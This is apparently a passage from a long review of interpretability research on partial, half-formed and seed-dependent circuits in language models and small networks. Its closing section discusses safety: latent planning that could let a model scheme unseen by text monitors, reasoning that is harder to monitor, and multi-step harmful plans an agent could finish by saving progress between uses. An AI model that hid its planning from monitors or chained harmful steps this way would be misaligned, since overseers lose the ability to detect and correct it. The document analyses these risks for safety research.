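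The spacing of checkpoints also affects when a circuit appears to form. Xu's main series for Pythia 1B jumps from step 512 to step 3,000, and the best induction head's selectivity rises from 4 to 172 in between, which gives the date of 6 billion tokens. In a separate check of the same model, Xu measured step 1,000, at about 2 billion tokens, and found that the highest selectivity was already 125. At least one head had therefore passed the limit of 50 by then, after a third of the tokens that the main series suggests.

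Anyone dating a circuit's formation also needs to specify what formed. In OLMo 1B, two of the three final induction heads had passed the limit by 10 billion tokens, but all three passed together only at the last checkpoint, after more than 3 trillion. Both dates are correct, but the first is when most of the final circuit was in place and the second is when all its members were.

A circuit can also form and then dissolve, as one did in one of Dong's artificial tasks with very little relevant data. Dating formation by the first crossing of 0.5 would give that circuit a formation date even though it did not last. Reporting a range, such as "from 0.1 to 0.9 between steps 2,000 and 8,000, and above 0.9 from then on", avoids most of these problems.

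### Trajectory or snapshot?

Developmental interpretability studies how mechanisms form during training. Kendiukhov says it relates to ordinary interpretability as embryology does to anatomy. It is useful for studying partial mechanisms mainly because a trajectory can separate cases that look the same in a snapshot. In OLMoE, one head had an induction selectivity of 25 when the circuit formed, and another had a selectivity of 20 at the end of training. In a snapshot, each would look like a weak induction head. But the first head's selectivity later rose to 165, while the second's had fallen from 59, and removing the second head at the end of training made almost no difference.

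A trajectory can also show which kind of growth is under way. Kendiukhov describes research on how models store new facts, in which a rough, unstable circuit appears quickly and its connections then settle. After that, training mostly makes the same structure more efficient. Two snapshots with equally low scores could come from different stages. A list of the circuit's parts may soon be out of date if it is made in the earlier stage, while the parts are still changing, but is likely to hold in the later stage, when only the strengths will change.

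However, a trajectory has every weakness of the score it tracks. A plot of selectivity over time would not show that OLMoE's fading heads still helped with induction. Xu needed ablations at particular checkpoints to find that out. A trajectory also cannot establish whether a half-formed circuit affects a finished model's answers. Interventions on that model are better evidence.

The trajectory is the better description when training will continue or when the question is why a mechanism is incomplete. It requires saved checkpoints, ideally many from early in training, when induction circuits form. Dong used Pythia and OLMo because they were the only public families with enough checkpoints, but OLMoE's first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, still comes too late to show how its induction heads formed.

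## What do half-formed and left-over circuits do to behaviour?

If a circuit needs all its parts, a half-formed version with some unreliable parts gives much less than half the benefit of the whole circuit, and at worst gives none. Some other unfinished circuits make a model perform worse than guessing.

### A model that gets worse before it gets better

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested three Pythia models on the Mary and John task throughout training. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name, so guessing would score 50%.

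Accuracy started near 50%, fell well below it, then rose to almost 100%. The 160M model reached its low point of 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000. The low points of the 410M and 1B models were 29.3% and 36.3%. The 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so the loss alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

At the low point, the model gave the repeated, wrong name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. Its first choice was some other token on 98.7% of prompts, so a user would hardly have noticed its preference for the wrong name. But a model that simply hadn't learned the task should score about 50%, so the consistent preference still needs an explanation.

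### The same information harms early and helps late

Dahiya and Blondin first disrupted the second mention of the repeated name. In a few early layers of the 160M model, they replaced the activity at the second "John" either with activity from a sentence that had a different name there, such as "Alice", or with random numbers of the same overall size. The table shows the average logit difference, which is positive if the model prefers the right name.

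| Activity at the second "John" | Low point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | −0.75 | +3.79 |
| Taken from a sentence with another name | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random | +0.17 | −0.34 |

At the low point, the model does better with noise in that position than with the original information. By the end of training, the same noise removes its preference for the right name. Random activity has as much effect as activity from another sentence, so the effect comes from losing the original information rather than from introducing a new name.

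Random activity at three other positions had effects that never changed sign. It helped at the first "John" and harmed at "Mary" and at the word after the first "John".

### Copying before suppression

In the finished GPT-2 circuit, some heads copy names to the output and others steer the model away from the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin attribute the low point to Pythia learning to copy names before it learns to suppress the repeated one.

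To test the copying half, the researchers looked for heads that were doing harm in the low-point model. They selected 21 of the 160M model's 144 heads on one set of prompts. On a separate set, they replaced each selected head's output at the last word with its average output over prompts with no repeated name, which avoids inserting any particular rival name. The logit difference rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In a further test on the 160M model, the selected heads had an effect of 1.09, while none of 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers exceeded 0.06.

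This shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the content that these heads read at the first "John", replacing it with what they would have read from another name. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads pass on whichever name they read.

To study the suppressing half, they found the head that contributes most to the right answer in the finished 160M model and traced it back through training. This head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

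| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 85% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93% | −6.22 |

An inactive suppressing head could explain why the model fails to identify the right name, but explaining why it gives the wrong name a higher probability also requires the copying heads.

In the most direct test, Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's weights from the finished model into the same head at the low point, leaving every other weight unchanged.

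| Model | Low point | With the transplanted head | End of training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed between −5% and 11% of the gap, so maturity alone does not make transplanted weights helpful. In the 410M model, adding eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%.

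The early suppressing head had a weaker output than the later one, and it also still had to learn where to attend and what to write. When the researchers multiplied its output by 16 in the 160M model at its low point, the logit difference only moved from −0.75 to −0.54. Hanna and Ameisen's planning features, by contrast, had a strong effect once amplified fivefold.

Two parts that are useful together can do harm when only one is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 and that of "John" by 3, because "John" appears twice, and that suppression lowers the logit of "John" by 5. With both parts, the model prefers "Mary" by 4. With copying alone, it prefers "John" by 1, which is −25% of the full benefit. Copying is still useful, because without it neither name would beat the thousands of other tokens.

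Ablating parts of a finished model is a poor guide to what its circuit did while it was forming, because removing a part does not recreate the half-formed circuit. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output with its average in the finished 160M model, accuracy fell to 78%, still far above the half-formed circuit's 32%. By then, other heads had learned to suppress the repeated name, and the early copying heads had become helpful as a group.

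An earlier workshop version of the work, *Detection Without Suppression*, reported that a probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether the name was repeated, even during the dip. That result alone doesn't show that the model detects the repetition and fails to act on it, because a probe already reached about 89% on the untrained network. When Dahiya and Blondin later removed the direction that encodes repetition, the model's accuracy at the low point fell further, to as low as 23%, which suggests that the probe had found real information but not the cause of the wrong answers.

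### How widely does this happen?

The dip is robust. Nine more 160M runs with a different seed, data order or starting weights all fell below 50%, with low points between 14.7% and 36.3%. The 160M model also fell to 34.2% with new names and new sentences, and to 2.9% on 34 less formulaic sentences that the researchers wrote by hand.

Evidence from other model families covers less of the explanation. In two GPT-2 models, replacing early information about the repetition helped at step 1,500 and hurt at the end of training, and the head that would later do the suppressing had almost no effect at step 1,500. In OLMo 1B, the reversal is clear, but the early harm is slight. Disrupting the second mention improved the logit difference by only 0.04 early in training and lowered it by 5.14 at the end.

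Other tasks gave mixed results:

- **Later years:** given "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 23. Disrupting the starting year helped early and harmed late in all three Pythia models. The 410M model was already right 55% of the time at the early checkpoint, so a part can work against the right answer without dragging accuracy below chance.
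- **Factual recall with a distracting second entity:** accuracy went from 57% to 8% and then to 92%. A head that later suppressed the distractor had almost no effect during the dip.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** disrupting a distracting noun helped slightly throughout training, with no reversal.

Nobody knows why copying comes first. It may be because copying is correct far more often than the exception in the training data. Dahiya and Blondin built a toy version in which a small network reads three symbols and has to output the last one, unless the first and last match, in which case it has to output the middle one. Ordinary examples made up 90% to 98% of the data. All ten runs fell below chance on the exceptions at some point, and in nine of them disrupting the repeated symbol switched from helping to harming. A common rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce the pattern,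 but nobody has shown that this is the cause in Pythia.

The explanation based on particular heads rests on three small models and one artificial task. Support for it is weaker in a fourth, separately trained 160M model, where replacing the copying heads' output improved the logit difference by 0.18, with an interval from just above zero to 0.36. The explanation doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues' finding that the algorithm stays stable once every type of head is present.

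### Parts that outlive their use

A circuit can also leave parts behind. The best-studied candidates are class-selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond much more to one class of image than to others. In *Position*, an essay on why AI research should study training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call these neurons "a vestigial remnant of early training" and write that they damage performance. There is better evidence that the neurons are left over from early training than that they damage performance.

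The usual measure is a selectivity index:

SI = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

Here *μ*max is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *μ*rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on goldfish and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for one that responds to a single class.

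*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the network relied on it. In networks trained on a small image dataset, more selective neurons tended to matter less, with a correlation of −0.43 that came mostly from the early layers.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn such neurons. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell over the next few, though not to zero. The last group of layers stayed selective, as you would expect so close to the output. In most of the earlier layers, ablating the selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later.

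Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers during training. A strong penalty from the start left the network clearly less accurate, but the same penalty made little difference if it began after one epoch or later. They speculate that selective neurons act as crude shortcuts while the network is still close to linear, and that later layers reuse whatever classes the early layers can already pick out.

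"Remnant" is a fair description, with two reservations. First, networks slowly recovered if the penalty stopped after the first few epochs, so early selectivity is useful but not essential. Second, a network penalised from the second epoch has most of its training left to develop a substitute. Its results show that a network can work without selective neurons, but they don't show that an ordinary finished network makes no use of them. In the finished networks, ablating selective neurons in the earlier layers did less damage than ablating random ones, but this does not mean it did no damage.

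The claim that selectivity does damage comes from *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which used a similar penalty throughout training. In one network, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, but lowering it below about 0.10 was harmful. In a second network, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy. In a third, cutting it by a factor of five lowered accuracy by half a point. The natural level of selectivity therefore did measurable harm in one of the three networks and was mostly unnecessary in the others. The benefit doesn't conflict with Ranadive and colleagues' result, because it came with a much milder penalty, and they also found that a mild penalty from the start made little difference.

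Left-over structure can also be useful. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a speech model that learned one language and was then switched abruptly to another. Traces of the first language remained, mainly in the lowest-level representations. They were not visible in the model's behaviour, but when it was trained on the first language again, it relearned that language's sound contrasts faster than models that had never been trained on it.

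### Scoring parts that do something else

A score based on the finished circuit would rate the low-point Pythia model as partly complete, because its copying heads have formed and its suppressing head has not yet formed. The score would be right about which components are present, but it would wrongly imply that the partial circuit improves performance, when it makes performance worse.

Faithfulness scores can mislead in a different way. At the low point, the model's logit difference is −0.75. If a proposed circuit gives −0.70 and ablating everything gives 0, the circuit's faithfulness is −0.70 / −0.75 = 0.93. The score is correct, since the circuit reproduces the model's preference, but a reader might think it means that the circuit does the task well. The ratio also becomes unreliable for a while as the model recovers, because the denominator, the model's logit difference, passes through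 zero. Reporting the raw logit differences next to the ratio avoids both problems.

The point in training at which a researcher selects the parts to study also matters. If Dahiya and Blondin had only traced the finished suppressing head back through training, they would have found an idle head and no reason for the wrong answers. They found the copying heads because they searched again at the low point. Xu similarly notes that some strong early induction heads later fade, so they never appear in a plot of the final circuit's heads.

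Parts that stay in a circuit can still change which other parts they interact with. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1B's circuit for subject-verb agreement, neurons at first pass information about grammatical number mainly through a head in layer 15. Later in training, they pass it mainly through a head in layer 13. Comparing only which neurons are in the circuit at two checkpoints would miss this change.

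Finished models need the same care, because parts that work against the right answer remain after training. The 26-head Mary and John circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, although it reproduces few of GPT-2 small's mistakes. They then added back 63 combinations of a head and a position that the circuit leaves out. On new prompts, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the prompts that the model gets right fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Many of the model's mistakes therefore depend on heads that a description of its successes can omit with almost no effect on the description's score.

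## What does it mean when only some training runs produce the mechanism?

Calling a mechanism probabilistic can mean two things. A trained model may contain a mechanism that works on only some prompts, or a training recipe may produce a fully working mechanism in only some runs, depending on the seed.

An average over training runs can hide whether the runs perform alike or split into successes and failures. Ten runs average 50% on a task if each scores 50%, but also if five score 100% and five score 0%. When every run scores 50%, any one of them is representative of the rest. When the runs split, testing one on thousands of prompts shows whether that run succeeded, but doesn't show how another run will score. Listing all ten scores would distinguish the two cases.

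Mechanisms that vary within one model are easy to find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for several variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Some of these failures may come from the discovery method, but others suggest the model uses different mechanisms for different wordings.

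Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found both patterns in one experiment. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 80 runs for each setting. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. The rules give different questions for "The unicorn that can sing does move". The structural rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "Does the unicorn that can sing move?", while a word-order rule that moves the first auxiliary gives "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" Accuracy on such test sentences is 100% for a model that always follows the structural rule and 0% for one that always follows the word-order rule.

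With three layers, the runs clustered around 70%, so most models applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some 0%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would also have been about 70%. Runs were more likely to learn the structural rule when trained on more data favouring it, but some learned the word-order rule even when all the relevant sentences favoured structure.

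### Two ways to sort a list

These scores describe behaviour, so two runs with the same score may still work differently inside. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* shows this with ablations. The researchers trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, a task that needs only one layer. Every run used the same training data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

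Every model learned to sort lists of 16 items perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted about 100% of lists, while the others sorted about 0%. The researchers call the models that can do without the layer single-stage and those that need it two-stage. Only the two-stage models could sort much longer lists.

The reason lies in the gaps between neighbouring numbers. If a list contains *K* different numbers between 1 and *N*, the average gap after sorting is

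(*N* + 1) / (*K* + 1)

With numbers up to 128, the average gap is 7.6 in a list of 16 but only 2.0 in a list of 64. Single-stage models have trouble telling close numbers apart. In two-stage models, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones.

The single-stage models therefore also have a mechanism that works on only some inputs, even though their scores are perfect. When trained on lists of 32 numbers, they placed only 89% of the numbers correctly if the list was a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, while the two-stage models made no mistakes. Such a list would appear in training about once in 10^39 examples, so ordinary testing at the training length would never find the problem.

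The split between 0% and 100% is partly a result of the scoring. A list counts as sorted only if every number is right, so a model can score near 0% and still place many numbers correctly. Without their second attention layer, most two-stage models still chose the next number correctly whenever it was one higher than the current one, so the ablation had removed only part of their ability. But the scoring can't explain why the intact models also fall into two groups on longer lists.

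The share of two-stage runs in sorting also depends on the initial weights and the range of numbers, so a figure like 26% applies only to one training setup. That was the share when both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 0.01. When the second layer's were raised to 0.013, all 100 runs were two-stage, and when the first layer's were raised to 0.012 instead, none were. With numbers up to 64, nearly all runs were single-stage, while with numbers up to 512, most were two-stage.

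The link between using the second layer and sorting longer lists is also specific to this design. With two attention heads in each layer, the models could sort longer lists whether or not they used the second layer.

### When the runs do not fall into two groups

The same study trained two-layer models to find the smallest number in a list, and on this task the single-stage models did better than the two-stage models on longer lists. Two-stage models tend to fail when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow, but they do better on some lists with repeated numbers. Using more of the network therefore doesn't always mean a better mechanism.

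In a third task, the models had to make change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, the correct output is the remainders 6, 1, 0. The results of removing the second attention layer varied much more than in sorting. Models that relied more on the layer tended to perform better with larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker than in sorting.

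The share of coin runs that count as two-stage depends on the threshold chosen. For sorting, almost any threshold gives the same share. The researchers also chose starting weights for the minimum and coin tasks that would make both kinds of solution common, so the frequencies in those tasks are weak evidence of how often each kind would appear under usual settings.

A classification rule can also create clear groups by itself. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a three-layer transformer with several thousand seeds on a task that requires an induction circuit, which the network could build in three ways. To classify each run, the researchers kept only one candidate circuit at a time and chose the one with the lowest loss. This is better than using accuracy to count mechanisms, since all three circuits can solve the task. But the rule assigns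 a run to one circuit even if two contribute, so the gap in loss between the best two circuits also matters.

### Circuit sizes across seeds

Biderman and colleagues complain that when researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it would also exist under a different random seed. A study by He and colleagues examined this question by measuring circuit size, the smallest number of components whose activity must be swapped to redirect the model's answer on more than 90% of prompts.

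One study began with 30 small recurrent networks that track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The circuit had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so the average of 2.7 units doesn't describe the circuit in any of them.

They then compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed. On the Mary and John task, the finished models were 91% to 99% accurate.

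| Heads in the smallest sufficient set found | Number of runs | Success rate of the best single head in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97.8%, 99.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 61.4%, 67.3%, 86.5%, 88.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 23.6%, 27.7%, 75.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 28.9% |

All ten runs can do the task, but they differ widely in how far the signal about which name to avoid is concentrated in one head, with no obvious split into two groups. It would therefore be wrong to say that two runs learned a one-head mechanism and the other eight failed to. Circuit size jumps when a success rate crosses the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 90% to 85% would raise the number of one-head runs from two to four. Two runs with the same circuit size can also differ more than two runs with different sizes. Among the three-head runs, the best single head succeeds 24% of the time in one and 75% in another.

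A run that concentrates one task in a single head may not do so for other tasks. One run had the weakest best head of the ten on the Mary and John task, at 23.6%, but the strongest on a task that requires choosing between "he" and "she", at 53.6%. On an induction task, every run's smallest sufficient set had at least twelve heads, so a mechanism spread across many heads can also be consistent across seeds.

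Other recipes show less variation. He and colleagues also tested five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, all trained with the same recipe but different seeds. In each one, exactly one pair of heads exceeded the 90% threshold, and no single head came close. GPT-2 small itself, trained with a different recipe, needs three heads. Five runs are too few to rule out an occasional exception, but they show that changing the seed does not always change the size of a circuit.

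### Sudden jumps and smooth averages

If runs differ in whether they learn a skill, comparing model sizes can be misleading. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so when a skill appears suddenly in the larger models, the smaller ones may have been able to learn it too but happened not to in their single runs. The invented figures below assume that each run scores either 0% or 100%.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
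|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The chance of success rises by the same amount at every step in size, so the average rises smoothly. The most common result still jumps between sizes 3 and 4, and no single run improves gradually. Someone who trained one model of each size might see a jump at any point from size 2 onwards, or see the skill appear and then vanish.

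Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually.

One abrupt change was the appearance of the first successful runs. One-layer models never managed the longer numbers, even when the researchers made them wider. Some runs succeeded once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only in larger models. The skill therefore required a minimum model size, which the researchers could easily have overestimated if they had trained only one model at each size.

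Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. But a jump in one series of models does not show that smaller models could never learn the skill.

The evidence from larger models is less direct, because training them many times is expensive. Zhao and colleagues took the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, and continued training each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher. The split mainly reflected whether a model had learned to answer in the required format,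 rather than whether it had the knowledge. The 80 versions also shared most of their starting weights, so fully separate training runs might vary more.

### Do all runs share a core?

Schiffman (2026) argues in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that, despite such differences, independently trained transformers share a compact mechanism, called an algorithmic core. The core is a small set of directions in a model's activity that is necessary and sufficient for a task. To find it, Schiffman looks for directions along which the activity varies a lot between inputs and to which the output is sensitive. Keeping only those directions should preserve performance, and removing them should reduce it to roughly chance.

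The simplest test used three small transformers trained on sequences of four symbols. Each symbol had a 75% chance of repeating and otherwise changed to the next one, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. Schiffman found a three-dimensional core within each model's 64-dimensional activity. With only the core, the models were 74.8% accurate, and without it they scored 24% to 26%, which is about chance. The three cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, but carried nearly the same information once a linear conversion had aligned them.

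This agreement is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems, because the task makes it almost inevitable. To predict the next symbol, a model has to represent which of four symbols is current, and distinguishing four symbols in a linear code takes up to three dimensions. Schiffman also fitted a rule for how each core changes from one symbol to the next and recovered the pattern of the training data. But any linear record of the current symbol would give the same result, because the symbols follow that pattern.

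The results on harder tasks are more informative. Three networks trained on addition with remainders all represented "add one" as a rotation, but used different sets of frequencies. For the Mary and John task, Schiffman studied six language models from four families and found cores at two positions, the repeated name and the last word. The smallest cores that passed all the tests had between 16 and 143 dimensions in total. When a linear rule linking the two positions in one model was converted to another model's coordinates, it predicted on average 60% of the second model's response at the last word to a swap at the repeated name. The second model's own rule predicted 77%. This is good evidence of shared structure, but it compares different model families and doesn't measure how much seeds vary.

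These results are largely compatible with the Pythia circuit sizes, because Schiffman studied the signal itself, whereas He and colleagues counted the heads that carry it. One head in one run and five heads in another could write the same information into the residual stream. Bayat Makou and colleagues make a similar comparison with biology, where structurally different parts can perform the same function.

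The sorting results are harder to reconcile with a strong reading of Schiffman's title. Single-stage and two-stage models may well share a core that is necessary and sufficient for sorting lists of 16, since both have to represent the next number. But whatever they share cannot explain why only one kind sorts longer lists. A search for common structure on familiar inputs would find what the task requires and could miss the part that determines how a model handles other inputs.

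The number of runs also limits the claim. Schiffman used three seeds for the main experiments on symbols and addition, and twelve for a set of controls on the symbol task. If a different solution arose in 26% of runs, as two-stage sorting did, there would be a 41% chance (0.74³) that none of three runs produced it, and about a 3% chance that none of twelve did.

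## How much weight should a partial mechanism carry in a safety argument?

A safety argument gives reasons to think that an AI system is safe enough to use, or that it is not. A partial mechanism, which only some training runs produce or which works on only some inputs, can be evidence for either conclusion. Researchers might find a safeguard that usually works, or the beginnings of a harmful ability, such as planning that a model does not write down. You could give such a finding as much weight as a clean circuit, give it less, or let the weight depend on whether it is a warning or a reassurance.

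### The case for equal weight

The best argument for equal weight is that safety depends on what a mechanism does, and an intervention can show this without a full explanation of how the mechanism works. Suppose switching off four attention heads stops a model from revealing passwords. The developer has learned something important, even if thirty other heads are involved and nobody knows what they do.

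Insisting on complete circuits would also exclude almost every circuit found so far. The Mary and John circuit is still incomplete after years of study, and researchers have had to revise explanations that once looked complete. Barez and colleagues cite networks trained on group operations, such as combining rotations of a shape. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Anyone who discounts partial explanations should therefore slightly discount those that look complete, too.

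The argument works well for effects that researchers measure while the model runs normally or after they remove something. It is weaker for effects that appear only when they add something. Hanna and Ameisen got mid-sized models to choose "an" by multiplying their planning features by five. Nothing multiplies those features in ordinary use, so the experiment shows only what the mechanism could do if it were stronger.

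### The case for less weight

A partial mechanism is often much less reliable than its individual parts. If four parts must all work and each works 70% of the time, independently of the others, the mechanism works about 24% of the time. A half-formed mechanism can also have the opposite effect to the finished one, as it did in the Pythia models that gave the wrong name a higher probability early in training.

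Another reason for caution is that partial mechanisms may be easy to find in harmless models. With a flexible enough method, even an untrained network can appear to follow a proposed algorithm. Suppose that 10% of models of some type are dangerous, and that 80% of the dangerous ones contain a detectable fragment of a harmful mechanism. These figures are invented, but they show what the weight of the finding depends on:

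| Share of harmless models with the same fragment | Chance that a model with the fragment is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 64% |

Finding the fragment barely changes the original estimate of 10% in the first row but changes it a great deal in the last, although the fragment is no more complete there. A fixed discount for incompleteness would not account for this difference. Researchers would do better to look for the same fragment in models they have good reason to consider harmless.

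A fixed discount also doesn't account for how a partial mechanism may strengthen in larger models. The larger Qwen-3 models were much better at choosing "an" than the smaller ones. Dismissing the weak planning features of the 4-billion-parameter model would have been right for that model, but it would have been a mistake to extend that judgment to a larger one.

### Why it matters what the claim is for

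The third view is that the same evidence can be strong as a warning but weak as reassurance, because reassurance requires ruling out every way the model could cause harm, and a warning needs only one. If researchers can explain 70% of the behaviour in which a model hides its mistakes, that is enough for a warning. But if they can explain 70% of the model's overall behaviour and find nothing harmful, the other 30% could still contain something harmful.

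The consequences of being wrong usually differ too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a partially formed mechanism will lead to a loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 20. An extra test that would prevent this harm is worth running if it uses 5 units, but delaying the model is not worthwhile if the delay loses 100. The finding can therefore justify a minor precaution even when the probability of harm is far too low to justify a major one.

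A reasonable objection to this view is that if every fragment counts as a warning, developers will soon ignore them all. The reply is that the purpose of a claim affects how much evidence a decision needs, but not how strong the evidence is. A fragment that most harmless models also contain is weak evidence of danger whatever the stakes. With that qualification, the third view is the most defensible. It keeps the first view's correct claim that a measured effect counts without a complete explanation, and the second view's correct claim that many fragments mean little.

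Weighing a partial mechanism also requires care about which claim it supports, because the same finding may give reason for both concern and reassurance. For example, evidence that a safeguard depends on a single component shows that the safeguard exists and also that someone could disable it.

### Two warnings: hidden planning and self-detection

Hanna and Ameisen argue that latent planning matters for safety because a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text. Their results give little sign that the Qwen-3 models could do this. The models prepared for a noun one word ahead, but seldom chose the words of a line of verse to fit its ending. Scheming would require a model to maintain a goal over a long task and choose many actions to serve it.

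These results are therefore poor evidence that current models scheme, but researchers have good reason to repeat the tests on larger models, because the tested ability improved with size and the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters. The tests also require few resources compared with training a model.

Newer models give another reason to look for weak planning mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it is doing, so a weak planning mechanism matters more than it would if the plan always appeared in the text. However,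 solving a problem silently is not the same as planning, and neither implies bad intentions.

Another partial ability is a model's detection of changes to its own internal states, which Anthropic tested in Claude models in 2025. The researchers added the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. In some successful trials, it reported noticing something before it had mentioned the concept, so it could not have worked out that a thought was injected by reading its own answer.

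A detector like this is much more useful when it reports something than when it doesn't. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Suppose it is 3%, and half of all trials include an injection:

- **The model reports an injection:** the chance that there was one is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) = 87%.
- **The model reports nothing:** the chance that there was one is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.97) = 45%, hardly lower than the 50% before asking.

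The 20% rate is impressive evidence that models have some access to their internal states. But a developer could not use this ability to show that nobody had tampered with a model, because the model usually misses the change. The injections were also artificial, so the result does not show how well a model can report states that arise in its ordinary work.

### Rare mechanisms and repeated use

A mechanism that seldom acts can still matter if people use the model often. If it acts with probability *p* each time, and the uses are independent, then:

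chance of acting at least once in *n* uses = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a harmful mechanism acts in 1% of uses, the chance that it acts at least once in 500 uses is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A popular model may handle that many requests in seconds.

But this follows only if the uses are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of training runs produce a model that does harm every time, and the other 99% produce models that never do. A company that trains one model and uses it 500 times has a 1% chance of seeing any harm, but if it does, it will see harm all 500 times. The expected number of harmful acts is five in both cases.

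The calculation also changes if the harm takes several steps. Suppose a model must complete five steps and succeeds at each 10% of the time.

| How the harmful act works | Chance of at least one in 500 uses |
|---|---|
| One step that succeeds 1% of the time | 99.3% |
| Five steps that must all succeed in the same use | 0.5% |
| Five steps, with progress saved between uses | Almost 100% |

In the second row, the chance per use is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. In the third, each step takes about ten attempts on average, so the model finishes after about 50 uses. An AI agent that can save files or write notes for later may be closer to the third row than the second. The argument that a multi-step plan will almost certainly fail therefore depends on the model being unable to keep partial progress. It also assumes that the steps fail independently, since the chance of finishing is higher if they tend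 to succeed on the same inputs.

Rare mechanisms are also hard to rule out by testing. If a mechanism acts in 1% of uses, a developer has a 5% chance of never seeing it act in 300 independent tests. So 300 tests in which it never acts are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%, but a rate slightly below 1% would still produce almost 10,000 harmful acts over a million uses.

### One example is enough to prove existence, but not absence

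The same asymmetry applies to claims about circuits. Finding one sufficient set of heads proves that such a set exists, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every candidate. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 481 million sets of five.

He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim in seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the Mary and John task, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each audit had four stages:

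1. **Search:** look for small sets of heads whose swapped activity changes the answer.
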